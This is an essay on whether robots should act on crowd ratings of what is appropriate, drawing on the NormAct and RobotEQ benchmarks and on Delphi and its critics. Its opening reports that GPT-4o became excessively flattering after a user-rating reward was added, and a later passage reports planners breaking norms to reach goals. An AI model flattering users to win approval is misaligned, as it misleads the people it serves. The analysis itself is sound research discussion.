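In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company wrote the following month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The ratings themselves were at least partly at fault, because people like flattery. A reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have had the same problem.

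### Judging a norm and acting on it

A robot may also have good information about norms and not use it. *NormAct* has 550 simulated scenes in which a planner can reach an ordinary goal with or without breaking a norm. To fetch an object, for example, the planner can ask the owner first or take it without asking. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned every scene under three conditions, in which they were given no mention of norms, a broad category such as traffic rules, or the exact rule.

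| Guidance | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad category | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Exact rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without guidance, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached it but broke the norm. They never followed the norm in scenes about washing used dishes or returning shared objects. When they had the exact rule, they followed it in 42.7% of the dishwashing trials and 50.0% of the shared-object trials.

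*NormAct* infers what the planners know about norms from how they behave once they have guidance. It doesn't separately test whether they can judge which plan is more appropriate, so it doesn't establish that they know the norms and ignore them. An experiment with Gemini 3 Pro suggests that much of the problem is failing to notice what matters in the scene. A written description of the relevant people and objects, with no mention of any norm, raised compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Stating the rule raised it only slightly further, to 70.4%. Providing five general norms from a large database instead raised it to only 24.5%.

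Guidance also increased the share of trials in which a planner failed because it sacrificed the norm for the task or the task for the norm, from 6.8% without guidance to 21.9% with the exact rule.

Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ*, tested judgement separately. Models classified 3,171 possible behaviours as proper or improper, based on images from a robot's point of view. At least three people had labelled each behaviour, and the majority label counted as correct. The main measure, macro-F1, averages a model's accuracy scores for the two labels so that both count equally. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models, with 73.91 out of 100, compared with 89.63 for people.

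GPT-5.5 was right about 74% of the time on the computer-generated images, which made up most of the dataset. This looks less impressive given that about 63% of the behaviours were proper, so a model that called everything proper would be right that often. The human labels are limited too, because the annotators had advanced degrees and backgrounds in AI and, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, lacked cultural diversity.

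GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 took both tests. Their macro-F1 scores for judging were 71.2 and 71.5, but these scores can't be compared directly with the 24.7% compliance in *NormAct* because the scenes and measures differ. To test properly whether models' actions match their judgments, researchers would need to have them judge and plan in the same scenes.

GPT-5.5 was sometimes too permissive and sometimes too cautious. It rated a robot loudly ordering a child away from dangerous medicine as appropriate, where the annotators wanted something gentler. When a couple fell silent after a quarrel, it rated only keeping still as appropriate for a counselling robot, while the annotators approved of offering water or fetching tissues. Raising the minimum score for acting would prevent some mistakes of the first kind but cause more of the second.

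### From approval to obligation

A robot that predicted ratings perfectly and always acted on them would not necessarily be doing what it ought to do. "Most people would rate this action a 5" is a fact about people. To conclude that the robot ought to do it, we need a further premise, such as "robots ought to do what most people find appropriate". That premise is a moral claim, and a survey can't establish it. Even if 95% of people agreed with it, their agreement would justify it only to someone who already accepted that majorities decide such questions.

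There is a good case for accepting something like crowd approval as a standard for robots in everyday life. One reason is legitimacy. A robot has to follow some standard, and if it doesn't follow the public's, it will follow its manufacturer's. Leibo and colleagues describe a shared sense of what is appropriate as one way societies settle conflicts. People can agree that a robot shouldn't interrupt a speech even if they disagree about what makes a good life.

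Another reason to rely on ratings is that they make a robot more predictable. People can relax around a robot if they know roughly what it will do, and one that acted on its own superior ethical theory would keep surprising them. Ratings also help a robot follow local custom. Norms depend so much on context that ratings from people who live in Cairo or Osaka would be a better guide to how a family there should receive guests than the judgment of an engineer abroad.

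One serious objection is that some norms are prejudiced. Leibo and colleagues point out that slavery once seemed appropriate to many people, and cite research showing that women are asked to do necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men, and agree more often. A robot that learned whom it is appropriate to ask for help with the dishes could learn to ask the women, which would be unfair even though it was predictable and followed local custom.

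Raters can also be wrong about what other people consider appropriate. If they base their ratings on those beliefs, as the landlords in the 1972 study might have done, a robot that follows the ratings could enforce a norm that few people support. Its behaviour would then give everyone more reason to think the norm was popular. Leibo and colleagues describe something similar in politics, where norms against political talk can keep people from learning that almost everyone dislikes the regime.

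The ratings leave out some of the people affected, such as the neighbour downstairs who hears the vacuum, the cleaner who has to work around the robot, and the toddler who is too young to fill in a questionnaire. Raters also bear no responsibility for the outcome. They get paid whether the robot later comforts or injures a guest, and they will probably never find out what happened. This weakens the argument from legitimacy, because voters, unlike raters, know what they are voting on, live with the result and can vote again.

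Crowd approval is most plausible as a justification for an action when the norm involved mainly helps people coordinate, mistakes are easy to undo, and the people affected can complain. For example, it is reasonable to ask a crowd how close a robot should stand. But even very high agreement would not justify having the robot serve one guest less politely than another because of the guest's ethnicity.

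### What Delphi learned from the crowd

The best-known attempt to teach a machine morality from crowd judgements is Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). For many of these, crowd workers wrote rules of thumb about situations taken from internet forums and an advice column, such as that running a blender at 5 a.m. is rude. Delphi learned to label an action as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and to add a short verdict like "it's rude". These labels are coarser than a 1-to-5 scale, but they are also based on crowd judgements.

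The number of separate human judgements is much smaller than 1.7 million. The largest source had 292,000 rules of thumb. The researchers turned these rules into questions, added context and created reversed versions, and this source alone supplied about 972,000 examples in one of Delphi's formats.

Delphi generalised well. It predicted that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the crowd's judgement on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a 2023 model.

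Some of the remaining errors were appalling. Delphi accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". It also labelled practising the drums okay at 12:15 and rude at 12:30. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute first billed Delphi as a "moral machine", but within days of its public release, visitors had drawn racist and sexist verdicts from it and the website carried a new disclaimer.

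The researchers also checked whether Delphi would agree that 213 groups of people have each of 38 human rights. It failed in 1.3% of cases overall and in 6.1% of cases about groups such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall failure rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original failures may reflect how the world is, since many poor people can't in practice exercise the right to own property. But a machine that advises people should distinguish how the world is from how it should be.

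### The critics and the reply

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that systems like Delphi are "unsafe at any accuracy". Delphi's developers had presented it as descriptive, meaning it records what people believe without taking sides. The critics reply that giving a moral verdict always means taking sides, and Delphi outputs "it's rude" rather than "most of our raters found this rude".

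Talat and colleagues also object to what they call the tyranny of the mean. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox. They argue that moral questions have no such measurable answer and that societies work them out through debate. Opponents of slavery, for example, changed people's minds by disagreeing with accepted opinion. Training a model on accepted opinion relies on the majority's view without letting anyone argue back, which they call "populism without democracy".

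Their last major objection concerns responsibility. Crowd workers can answer for their own judgements, but they don't control the new verdicts that a model derives from them, and the model can't answer for anything. Someone harmed by one of these verdicts may find that nobody holds the view behind it.

Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has published moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They argue that Delphi can be useful despite conflicting judgements, because philosophers also start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They suggest that anyone who believes in moral truth could see averaging as a way to approach it, much as the average of many guesses comes close to the number of marbles in a jar.

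The comparison with a survey works when a researcher reads Delphi's answers as data, but it doesn't fit some of the uses Delphi's developers tested. In one experiment, Delphi scored possible next sentences for a story, and the program chose the most morally positive ones. This is the same as taking the highest-scoring action, and a program that does this uses the scores as a standard for what to do, whatever its developers intended.

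The marbles don't help much either, even if there are moral truths, because averaging can't remove a prejudice that most raters share.

But the critics' alternative is incomplete. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines with ordinary safety features, and point out that a seat belt protects people without any understanding of ethics. A bumper and a speed limit would also make a household robot safer, but they wouldn't determine whether it should vacuum during a speech. Its designers have to settle that somehow, even if they don't use people's opinions to do it.

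By 2025 the claims had become more modest. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, most of whom they say were educated, white crowd workers. They write that it "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday ethical decisions, and leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a successor ever should. They still think machines need "moral textbooks", but this claim is much weaker and much easier to defend than the claim to have built a moral machine.

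### Adding principles to crowd judgements

The 2025 paper also develops a proposal, drawn from the philosopher John Rawls, to combine crowd judgements with explicit principles. Rawls suggested in 1951 that one could find common patterns in many people's moral judgements, and added in 1971 that ethics must "work from both ends". General principles can correct widely held judgements, and judgements about cases can show that a principle needs changing. Philosophers call the result of this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium.

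For Delphi+, Jiang and colleagues collected more crowd judgements on questions that visitors had asked, many of them about race, gender and other identities. This lowered the failure rate on the human-rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. The crowd still supplied all the answers, and principles only influenced which questions the researchers asked.

The other version, Delphi-HYBRID, uses actual rules. It breaks a situation into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation, its parts and rephrased versions. It adds verdicts from rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. The program marks contradictory verdicts, then searches for a set that keeps as much total weight as possible while avoiding contradictions. A majority vote among the remaining verdicts decides the answer.

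When the crowd and a principle conflict, a weighted vote decides the answer. Delphi's verdict on the whole situation has a weight of 3 and each verdict from a rule has a weight of 1, so a single rule against killing can't outweigh the crowd. The researchers chose these weights because they worked well on test cases, and a majority vote of crowd workers had set the correct answers for the difficult cases. In practice, the principles counted to the extent that they helped predict what a crowd would say. Accuracy improved by 3.7% on difficult cases and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. An advantage of the system is that anyone can trace which verdicts led to the answer.

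This is a sensible way to catch mistakes the crowd itself would reject, such as approving of genocide for the sake of jobs. But it isn't a good way to correct a prejudice the crowd shares, because a rule against it would make the predictions less accurate and could end up with a lower weight.

Correcting a shared prejudice requires letting some principles override the ratings. A robot could have a short list of things it never does, however highly people rate them, such as treating guests worse because of their ethnicity, and use ratings to choose among everything else. Writing the list means overruling some people. Jiang and colleagues admit this about their own human-rights test, which excludes the views of anyone who supports slavery. Fixed rules can also be wrong in unusual situations, as when a ban on entering an occupied bathroom stops the robot from helping someone who has collapsed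 inside. But a family that objects to a written rule can find out what it says, who wrote it, and whom to complain to.
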